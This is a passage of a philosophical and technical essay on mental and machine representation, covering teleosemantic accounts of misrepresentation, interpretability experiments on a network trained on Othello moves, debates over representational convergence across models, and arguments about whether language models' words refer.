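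### Can a probability be false?

A theory of misrepresentation must also apply to single occasions. A frog that snaps at a drifting seed has made an error about that seed, even if its eyes usually serve it well. The value of information and Rovelli's $M$ are both averages, so neither can be used to identify an error on a single occasion.

The content that Kolchinsky and Wolpert assign to a state can't be wrong on a particular occasion, because it is a list of probabilities. Suppose that when a bacterium is in a certain internal state, food is on the left 90% of the time, and that all of this correlation matters to its survival. The state's content is then a 90% chance of food on the left. This is correct even when the food is on the right, just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 90% chance of rain. The list could become wrong only if the frequencies changed, for example because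 the food supply changed.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a better tool for this purpose, although they don't connect it with misrepresentation. After the optimal scrambling, they score each combination of a system's state and a condition of the environment. A negative score means that the actual condition is less likely given the system's state than it would be if the state were unknown.

Suppose a frog has a fly in view 10% of the time, a seed 10% of the time and neither 80% of the time, and its signal fires for both flies and seeds.

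| What is in view | Score of the signal before scrambling | Score after the optimal scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | +2.32 | +2.32 |
| Seed | +2.32 | −0.85 |
| Neither | −∞ | −0.85 |

Before scrambling, the signal indicates flies and seeds equally, which is the disjunction problem again. But if a snap at a seed wastes no more energy than a snap at nothing, the frog would do just as well if its wasted snaps came at random moments when there was no fly. The optimal scrambling therefore groups "seed" with "neither". A signal triggered by a seed then gets a negative score, so under the theory it can count as misleading on that occasion. Flies and seeds can thus be distinguished by their different effects on the frog's survival, though not by correlation alone.

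Oddly, this solution makes the signal's content after the scrambling a 50% chance of a fly, a 44% chance of nothing and a 6% chance of a seed, although the real signal never fires when nothing is there. The scores can also conflict with the value of information. The agent that fled from food had information with a negative value, but its target would never get a negative score. The villagers remain a problem too, because their belief in spirits scores well wherever there is malaria.

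### Stretching the word "meaning"

Krzanowski (2020), in *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, objects to calling such correlations "meaning". Krzanowski argues that Rovelli's proposal may close the gap between physics and meaning, but only by "stretching the meaning of meaning itself". The paper objects that a bacterium's reactions are very far from Bach's fugues, and that attributing meaning to plants and single cells comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere. Krzanowski would keep the word for something that agents create by thinking. On this view, physical information exists even if no one interprets it, but it has no meaning until an agent does.

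The comparison with panpsychism is unfair, because the survival definition was designed to exclude things like rocks. The alternative also leaves the main question open, since Krzanowski admits nobody knows exactly how thinking agents create meaning. The complaint about the word itself is stronger, because when people say a belief has meaning, they normally imply that it could be false even if it were useful, and the survival definition does not capture this.

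Rovelli replies that he offers only the first link in a chain from physics to the mind. That is reasonable for a bacterium, whose internal state matters to it only through what it makes the bacterium do. But for human beliefs, the later links would have to provide most of the explanation, including how a thought about 1066 differs from a thought about 1067, and how the villagers can be wrong about spirits while avoiding the right marshes.

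## What a network trained on Othello moves represents

Researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network and alter any of them. This lets them come close to changing a single belief while leaving the rest as it was, which nobody can do in a villager's brain. The best-studied example is a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a study of whether language models only pick up statistical patterns in sequences or also form internal representations of whatever produced the sequences.

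The earlier cases suggest that an internal state should be called a representation of the board only if it carries information about the board, later parts of the network use the state, and it can be wrong.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the trapped discs. A disc can change colour several times in a game, but a list of moves gives only the squares where players placed discs.

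Li and colleagues used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each of its eight layers updated a list of 512 numbers, called activations, for every move so far. Its vocabulary was 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the centre. Given part of a game, the network assigned a probability to every possible next move, and training adjusted its connections to make the actual next move more probable. Nobody gave it the rules or told it which squares were next to each other.

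The training data were 20 million games in which a computer chose legal moves at random, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not which ones win. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether it had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate was still 0.02%.

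### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the world from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than its 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

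*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the possible objection that the nonlinear probe might have computed the board state itself. An earlier follow-up study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), had already largely answered it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to report whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Linear probes had failed on colour because a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so recovering its colour requires combining ownership and turn in a way that no weighted sum can.

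A probe's accuracy is evidence about mutual information. By Fano's inequality, a probe that is wrong 0.4% of the time leaves at most about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about each square, on average. But the moves and the rules together determine the board, so the list of moves already contained all the information about it. A network that merely copied the list into its activations would have as much Shannon information about the board as one that kept track of every flip. The success of a linear probe also shows that the information is in a form that a very simple mechanism can extract. Baker and colleagues call this a usable format, and they distinguish it from information being useful for the system's goals and from information actually being used.

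High accuracy can also be less impressive than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well one could guess the board by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all the flips. This method is right about 80% of the time. Garg then measured how much of the remaining gap each probe closed:

$$\frac{\text{probe's accuracy} - \text{accuracy without flips}}{1 - \text{accuracy without flips}}.$$

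A linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. A nonlinear probe closed 45% of the gap. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap, which is good evidence that the activations reflect the flips. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

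### Changing the board inside the network

A tree's rings carry information about its age that the tree never uses, and the same could be true of the board inside the network. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations:

1. They gave the network part of a game and picked a square, for example one with a white disc.
2. In a middle layer, they adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe reported a black disc there.
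3. They repeated the adjustment in every later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.
4. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, and counted the mistakes.

Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes, because they were still right for the original board. After the edit, they averaged 0.12. Nanda and colleagues achieved much the same result more simply by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. They could also erase a disc, which reduced the average from 2.73 mistakes to 0.02.

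Editing resembles the scrambling that Kolchinsky and Wolpert used to define semantic information, but it replaces a piece of information instead of destroying it. The closest equivalent of scrambling for networks is amnesic probing, which removes a piece of information from the activations and measures the effect on the output. Editing is a more specific test because almost any damage to a network would spoil its predictions, but random damage would be very unlikely to make it predict the legal moves for a particular different board.

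The two methods also use different measures of success. Scrambling measures the effect on survival. This network continues to exist however badly it predicts, so on the survival definition its activations contain no semantic information about the board. Editing measures the effect on predictions of legal moves, which matter only because researchers trained the network to make them.

The network uses more than its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that simpler cues may be enough by then, since an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, reducing the average number of mistakes from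 1.99 to 0.11.

### A board that can be read but not edited

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, separated information from use by changing the game's rules. They trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and three simpler variants. They edited the board in several ways, including with a linear probe and a "reverse map" trained to turn a board into activations.

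In the table, a reading score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing each square's most common state. An editing score of +1 means the predictions on the affected squares fit the edited board, and −1 means they still fit the original.

| Rules | Reading the board from the moves | Reading it from the network | Editing with the probe | Editing with the reverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
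| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Place next to one's own disc, with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Place next to one's own disc, without flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, without flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The last row is the clearest case of information that the network doesn't use. In that variant, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but no edit has any real effect. To predict legal moves, the network only needs to track which squares are full.

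Brodjian and colleagues explain the results with an idea from computational mechanics, a branch of the theory of prediction. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same expectations about the future:

$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past, and training does not favor keeping more information than that. In standard Othello, this summary may be close to the full board, because the complicated rules leave few simpler summaries that predict equally well.

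A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Under rules where players place discs next to their own and nothing flips, legal moves still depend on the discs' colours, yet the usual edits failed. When the researchers trained the reverse map on a single point in the game instead of all points, its score rose to +0.86. The network did use the colours at that point, but researchers couldn't detect this with one map for the whole game.

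The standard network also shows that information can remain in a network after it is no longer used. Editing with the probe or the reverse map worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards, when the network was already computing the legal moves. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, a probe could still read the board from the last layers with over 99% accuracy.

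### The board or a summary of the moves?

Suppose a pattern of activations occurs whenever C4 holds the current player's disc, and therefore after every list of moves that leaves such a disc there. The pattern might represent the disc, or it might only sort lists of moves into groups. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a list of moves and the rules determine a unique board, so in legal games, whenever one description applies, the other does too. The same disjunction problem arose in the pond where every small, dark, moving thing was a fly.

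Li and colleagues edited 1,000 positions to produce boards that no sequence of legal moves could reach. The average number of mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the edits worked at least as well as they did for reachable boards. The edited states couldn't be summaries of legal move sequences, but the later layers still produced the right moves for those boards.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides further evidence from networks trained on two games at once. In one experiment, both games were standard Othello, but each word stood for a different square in the second game than in the first. The directions that encoded the two boards looked unrelated at first. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity between them was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had learned the same structure for both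 games despite their different vocabularies.

In another experiment, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line flipped in the second game, so the same moves could lead to different boards in the two games. A probe trained on one game could edit the board of the other almost as well as a probe trained on that game. A small circuit in the middle layers helped determine which rules the network applied. Chawla and colleagues measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the other game. Standard Othello's share was 48%, but they could reduce it to 1% or raise it to 68% by steering the circuit, without changing the list of moves.

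The board is therefore a better description of the content than the list of moves. This description also fits Millikan's emphasis on the consumer, because the later layers get the legal moves right only if the discs are where the activations indicate. But "the board" here can mean only a pattern of relations among squares. Swapping the rows and columns turns C5 into E3 and leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so random games would have the same statistics with the names exchanged. Only the researchers' labels, and nothing in the network, determine whether its token for C5 stands for that square or for E3.

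### How the network can be wrong

Researchers can deliberately create an error by editing the network's activations. If the game has a white disc on E6 and the edited activations indicate a black one, the network predicts moves that would be legal only if the disc were black. To call the activations false, we need a reason to judge them against the actual game rather than the imaginary one they fit. Training provides that reason, because it shaped these activations to help predict moves in actual games. On theories like Shea's, which allow learning as well as evolution to provide functions, this is enough for the activations to have a function they can fail to perform.

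The network also makes mistakes without any interference. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game to about 7% near the end. Li and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 0.01%, because they counted only illegal moves that were the network's top prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that their board probes also became less accurate towards the end. Perhaps the activations indicate some discs incorrectly, and the network predicts moves that would be legal on the board they indicate. That would be misrepresentation that no experimenter caused, but the two trends don't establish it, because the network may instead be relying on shortcuts late in the game.

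Cao and colleagues also looked for signs of illegal moves inside the network. They measured how far its activations shifted from one move to the next, and combined the shifts just before and after each move into a score. The score was higher for an illegal move than for a legal one in about 68% of comparisons. An observer can therefore detect a trace of illegal moves in the activations, but the study did not test whether the network uses that trace, which it would have to do to detect its own mistakes.

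Training on different games can give a much poorer result. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The network's activations may have carried plenty of information about the board, but its predictions depended on both the position and how the game had reached it.

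### Do all networks converge on one model of reality?

The similarities between Othello networks are a small example of a broader claim about neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks represent things more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They proposed that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind appearances.

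To test this, researchers give a set of pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then compare the activations. A local measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. A global measure compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Both kinds of score were higher for more capable language models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores by chance. With $n$ items and $d$ activations per item, the global score for two unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, so wider models look more alike. The local measure is much less affected. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, however many activations they have. Researchers also usually compare every layer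 of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired at random, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best match. This is a full scrambling of the correspondence between the two models. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time, the corrected version of a score $s$ is

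$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 would fall to 0.17 if $\tau$ were 0.4. After the correction, the correlation between a standard global measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the measure's scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the local measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues write that their version of the hypothesis "refines rather than refutes" the original. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly found that agreement weakens when models must also match closely on distances.

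Other researchers disagree about how much even the local result shows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models drops as the number of items grows, and that the original trend does not continue in recent models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly due to the larger dataset, in which an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it and so harder to match. It concludes that global convergence "remains open". According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but agreement between vision and language models is still far below that between two models of the same kind. There is fairly good evidence that models share some structure, but only weak evidence that they are all converging on a single one.

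### Why agreement does not determine content

Even perfect agreement would not establish what the models represent. The "statistical model of reality" they are supposed to converge on is a table of how much more or less often events occur together than they would by chance, the same scores that Isaac used to define the content of smoke. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this table is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. Supporters of the hypothesis could answer that the similarities inside a network might come to match the numbers in the table. But the network would then have captured a set of correlations, and its activations could still be about any of the correlated things.

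Landau and Keren make this argument with the disjunction problem. Suppose two networks each have a state that occurs in response to dogs and to horses in poor light. The networks agree completely, but their agreement does not settle whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Measures of agreement cannot even distinguish the original fire alarm from the rewired one, because both group the same occasions together and so would count as a perfect match.

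Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To learn what those structures represent, they recommend studying what the activations do in a particular task and which parts of the network use them. The Othello experiments did this for a network trained only on moves on a 64-square board.

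## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

In the Othello network, only the researchers' labels connected the token for C5 with that square, so it could as easily have stood for E3. A language model also learns to predict sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But people wrote its training text about cities, illnesses and coconuts, and readers take the model's own sentences to be about those things too. Philosophers use "reference" for the relation between the word "Paris" and the city of Paris. If a model's words do not refer, its sentences only look like statements, and its readers supply all the meaning. Whether the words refer is a separate question from whether the model understands them, because the words on a printed page refer even though the page understands nothing.

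### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to match characters by their shapes and pass back good answers in Chinese. Searle's premises are that the person does not understand Chinese and that a computer running a program does nothing more than the person does. He concluded that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding them.

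The conclusion follows only if nothing else in the room understands Chinese either, and the argument depends mostly on this extra premise. Critics answer that the person is one part of a larger system, as a neuron is one part of a brain. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rule books and still not understand Chinese. The dispute is hard to settle without an account of understanding, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) criticises Searle for never giving one.

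In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked the narrower question of how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where looking up one string of characters just leads to more strings. His argument depends on the premise that symbols cannot get their meaning entirely from other symbols. This is hard to deny for words like "horse", because the same network of links between symbols could fit many different subjects.

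Unlike Searle, Harnad thought the problem had a solution. He proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, and using neural networks to learn which sensory features distinguish one kind of object from another. *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a dialogue between Harnad and the language model GPT-4, contrasts a test of conversation alone with one in which a robot's words must also fit what it can do in the physical world. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a sensory representation is just another representation, so a robot's stored image of a horse must itself be about horses before it can make the word "horse" about them.

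The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the grounding problem to language models. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to get across. A system trained only to predict strings of text encounters expressions but never intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which go together.

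Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways, impersonating the other. It handles small talk well, and when she describes how to build a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because the other castaway often said that. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

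The story includes a prediction that a system trained only on text will eventually make a mistake that exposes it. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models were already giving plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore changed the story so that the castaways never notice the octopus, leaving only the claim that its messages would still mean nothing.

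That claim depends on the premise that text contains too little to connect words with things. Text carries Shannon information about the world, since what people write depends partly on what is there. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a case in which this information does not settle what a model's words mean. In their case, people speak English*, a language with the same grammar and patterns of words as English but very different meanings. A model trained on their writing would plausibly end up with the same connections as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. Nothing inside the model would make its words English rather than English*, just as mutual information could not distinguish the original fire alarm from the rewired one.

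### Bats, boots and intentions

In their main argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that language models' outputs are meaningless. They argue that what a speaker or a machine produces has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models do not have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the premise about intentions with an example. A woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes she is looking at the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners take her to be talking about the sports equipment, which would make her sentence true, but most people would say it is false because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this dependence on intentions is general, since any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. For example, "There is something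 in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be about a car.

The intentions they require are modest. A child can mean something by a word without having any concept of meaning. The child only needs a concept that is about bats and that explains why the child says "bat". Because this requirement is so easy to meet, the argument depends mainly on the premise that language models cannot meet it.

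Hattiangadi and Schoubye support that premise by pointing out that models learn from text alone and by describing how models work. Software divides text into tokens by how often strings of letters occur, not by what they mean. The word "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it stands for the animal or the equipment. And training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if a model has any beliefs, they must be about tokens.

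These points prove less than they seem to. Tokenising need not lose any information, because software can turn the tokens back into the original text. It doesn't mark which units are meaningful, but the sounds a child hears don't either. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a transformer also adjusts its representation of a word to the context, so "play" in "the children play" gets a different vector from "play" in "theatrical play". The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, but it came to use a record of the board. None of this shows that language models have intentions, but a model could still have an internal state that corresponds to the flying animal and explains why it produced the word "bat". This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. It is still unclear whether such a state would be about the animal or only about a pattern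 in text.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, they still have to explain why chatbots are so useful. They answer that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text, as readers might with a sentence that an ant happened to trace in the sand. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. For example, a reader who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats assumes that "bat" stands for the animal, and so learns something true.

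### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, also compare models with ants, but they think models may be more like people. In their example, Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete and repeats the claim in a text message. The claim is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but it is still about Peano. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead.

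Externalism is the view that a word's history can determine what it refers to, whatever is in the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam defended it with a story about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also observed that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still refer to beeches, because they rely on experts to know the difference.

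Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model does not need experience of the world for its words to refer. It learns from strings that already have a history, and the history of "Peano" leads back to Peano. The example of English* is compatible with this conclusion. It shows that a model's connections do not determine reference by themselves, since two models with identical connections could refer to different things, as people on Earth and Twin Earth do.

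The argument works only if a language model belongs to the community whose words it uses, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they cannot prove this. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages from his brainwaves, but he learns to use it competently. Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. However, Izzy is a human who sends messages like "Get me out of here!", and people may count him as a speaker because he wants something.

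A word's history is not always enough to determine what a speaker refers to. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, pointed out that a person might hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to a pet aardvark. The name's history leads back to the emperor, but the person is now talking about the aardvark. Kripke therefore held that a name keeps its referent only if the person who picks it up intends to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a slight, implicit intention of this kind may be necessary and leave open whether models can have one.

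Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that the intention may not be needed. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing, and they think a model's outputs get their meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy has meaning only because it preserves Carson's text, whereas a model composes new text. This is a good reply about whole sentences but a less convincing one about names, because a new sentence about Carson can still contain a name that the model took from text about her.

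A model's words may well refer to things simply by inheriting their reference from people's words, but this does not explain meaning in physical terms, because it assumes that people's words already refer. Grice's account of word meaning in terms of speakers' intentions had the same limitation.

### Truth as a target of training

Coelho Mollo and Millière aim to show that a model's internal states have content of their own. They call this the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors instead of the symbols Harnad considered. A representation may be called "grounded" because it is linked to the world, to the senses, to other words, to what a conversation partner has in mind, or to a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only a link to the world can solve the problem, since the others connect representations to more representations. Cojocariu (2026),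 in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees on this point but regards the problem as unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution uses the two main conditions of teleosemantics. The state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text supplies the information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes a significant difficulty with this step. People often write about things that are absent, fictional or merely possible, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

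To find a function, Coelho Mollo and Millière look to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage that usually follows training on text prediction. People rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the language model then learns to give answers that this network scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, whereas a next-token prediction is correct if it matches the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training gives a model the function of producing true statements, so that a false statement is a misrepresentation and not just an unlikely string of words.

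However, people reward answers they believe to be true, so if the raters share a mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it. One could then say that the model's function is to produce answers that convince raters, much as one could say that the frog's signal means a small dark speck. Following Millikan, one could reply that the model's function is to produce true answers, since convincing answers were useful to people only because most of them were true. It seems no easier to choose between these descriptions in the model's case than in the frog's.

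Schüle doubts that human feedback does much to change what models can represent, because it mainly changes their outputs, and earlier models had similar abilities without it. This is a good reason to think feedback does not create the internal states. Feedback could still give them a new function, because on a historical theory an old state can acquire a function when some process starts to preserve it for a new reason.

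Wojciech Kryszak made a different objection in a comment on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. Engineers tune a machine's controller until it behaves successfully, much as they train a language model, and in both cases people judge the success. A supporter of the theory could accept that such controllers have very simple contents. But if a model gets its standard of truth from people who already know what their own words mean, its training explains how content can pass from people to machines, but not how content began.

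### When the inside of a model mirrors the world

Some researchers have looked for a link to the world in the structure of a model's activations. A structural correspondence is a way $f$ of pairing internal states with external things so that a relation $R$ among the states matches a relation $S$ among the things:

$$R(a,b) \text{ holds exactly when } S(f(a), f(b)) \text{ holds.}$$

In practice the match is usually approximate. Williams describes several examples. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave language models prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". The similarities among the models' activations modestly matched those among the colours themselves, although the models had learned only from text. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from models' activations.

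Williams argues that a correspondence between a system's internal states and the world gives those states content only if the system uses it. Correspondences alone are too easy to find. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain, for example, might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. To use a correspondence, the system's later processing must respond to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world.

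There is some evidence that later processing responds to them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models that answered questions about capital cities, and found that certain layers added a particular vector to the activations. Adding the same vector themselves changed a model's output from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and from "China" to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

Showing that success depends on a match with the world is harder, because patterns in text also match the world. If people use words for similar colours in similar contexts, a model could mirror the colours just by mirroring how people use the words. What counts as success also depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody noticed. A model trained only to predict text would still be right to continue "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because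 most people would write that, but the same answer would be wrong for a model whose function is to give true answers.

A model that only predicts text might still represent real geography as a step towards its predictions. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting a model's activations to fit the world better and, separately, to fit patterns in text better, then comparing the effects on its performance. The test needs cases where the patterns in text differ from the facts. For example, "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", its capital.

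Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023. When they shifted a model's activations away from a city's correct coordinates, the model became worse at naming the country the city was in. But they did not try the rival adjustment towards patterns in text. They also scored the models by whether their answers were true, although these models had learned only to predict text. Williams concludes that there is a serious possibility that text-only models represent the real world, and that only further experiments can settle the question. This is a fair conclusion, and the Othello experiments show that such tests can succeed, since they separated the board from the list of moves.

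### Images, tools and training on success

The octopus had never seen a coconut, but many current models take in images as well as text, use software tools and control robots. PaLM-E, an early example that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, combined a language model with a network trained on images, then learned from sequences that mixed words with other kinds of input.

Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to such models, because they restricted it to systems trained only to predict strings. The part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that depends on purely textual data does not apply either, but the part about tokens and prediction still does. Harnad's dictionary is less of a problem for a model that can connect words with sensory input and actions, which is roughly the remedy he proposed. Searle's argument never depended on text. He considered a version with a robot and replied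 that the person in the room could handle symbols from the robot's camera without knowing where they came from.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model's words can refer to things even if the model has no images or body, and that having either is not enough for reference. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. They argue that this training connected words with images but did not give CLIP the function of being right about the world. The robot system SayCan uses a language model to break down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which other parts of the system carry out. The language model does not learn from whether the robot succeeds, so having a body does not change what the model's states are about.

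Training on success could affect whether a model's words refer to anything. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of a robot's actions, so that their training connects perception, action and results. Such training preserves some internal states because they help the system to bring about a particular outcome. For example, the reward might depend on whether a cup is on a shelf rather than on whether a rater finds a sentence about the cup convincing. Whether the state means "cup" or "whatever looks like a cup to the camera" is still an open question, but the same question arises for animals.

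In 2020, Hill and colleagues had already used rewards to train a simpler system. Their agent explored a virtual environment, and when it looked at an unfamiliar object it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". It was then rewarded for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's names for these virtual objects refer to them. The agent also learned to pick out the right object, which Bender and Koller said the octopus could not do because it had only ever encountered words.

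Coelho Mollo and Millière add that when a model works with tools and an external memory, it is unclear whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole system. They also suggest that a model's content may not match any human concept.

### Does meaning require consciousness?

Searle argued in 1990 that a mental state can be about something in its own right only if it is conscious or could become conscious. If he is right and language models are not conscious, no amount of training on success will give their states content of their own. Their words could still have the kind of meaning printed words have, which Searle thought derives from people's minds.

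Teleosemantic theories generally do not require consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that neurons in the visual cortex can represent edges without knowing anything about them, and they do not claim that language models understand anything or have minds. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether intending to use a word as others do requires consciousness, so a reader who thinks it does could accept externalism and still deny that a model's words refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument depends on intentions and does not use consciousness as a premise.

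Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend judging intentionality, understanding and consciousness each on its own evidence. They call the tendency to sense a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what is gained by showing that a model's states refer if this is not evidence of understanding. One gain is that the model itself can be wrong. If its states refer, a chatbot that gives the wrong capital has represented the world falsely, rather than merely producing a string that its readers interpret as false.

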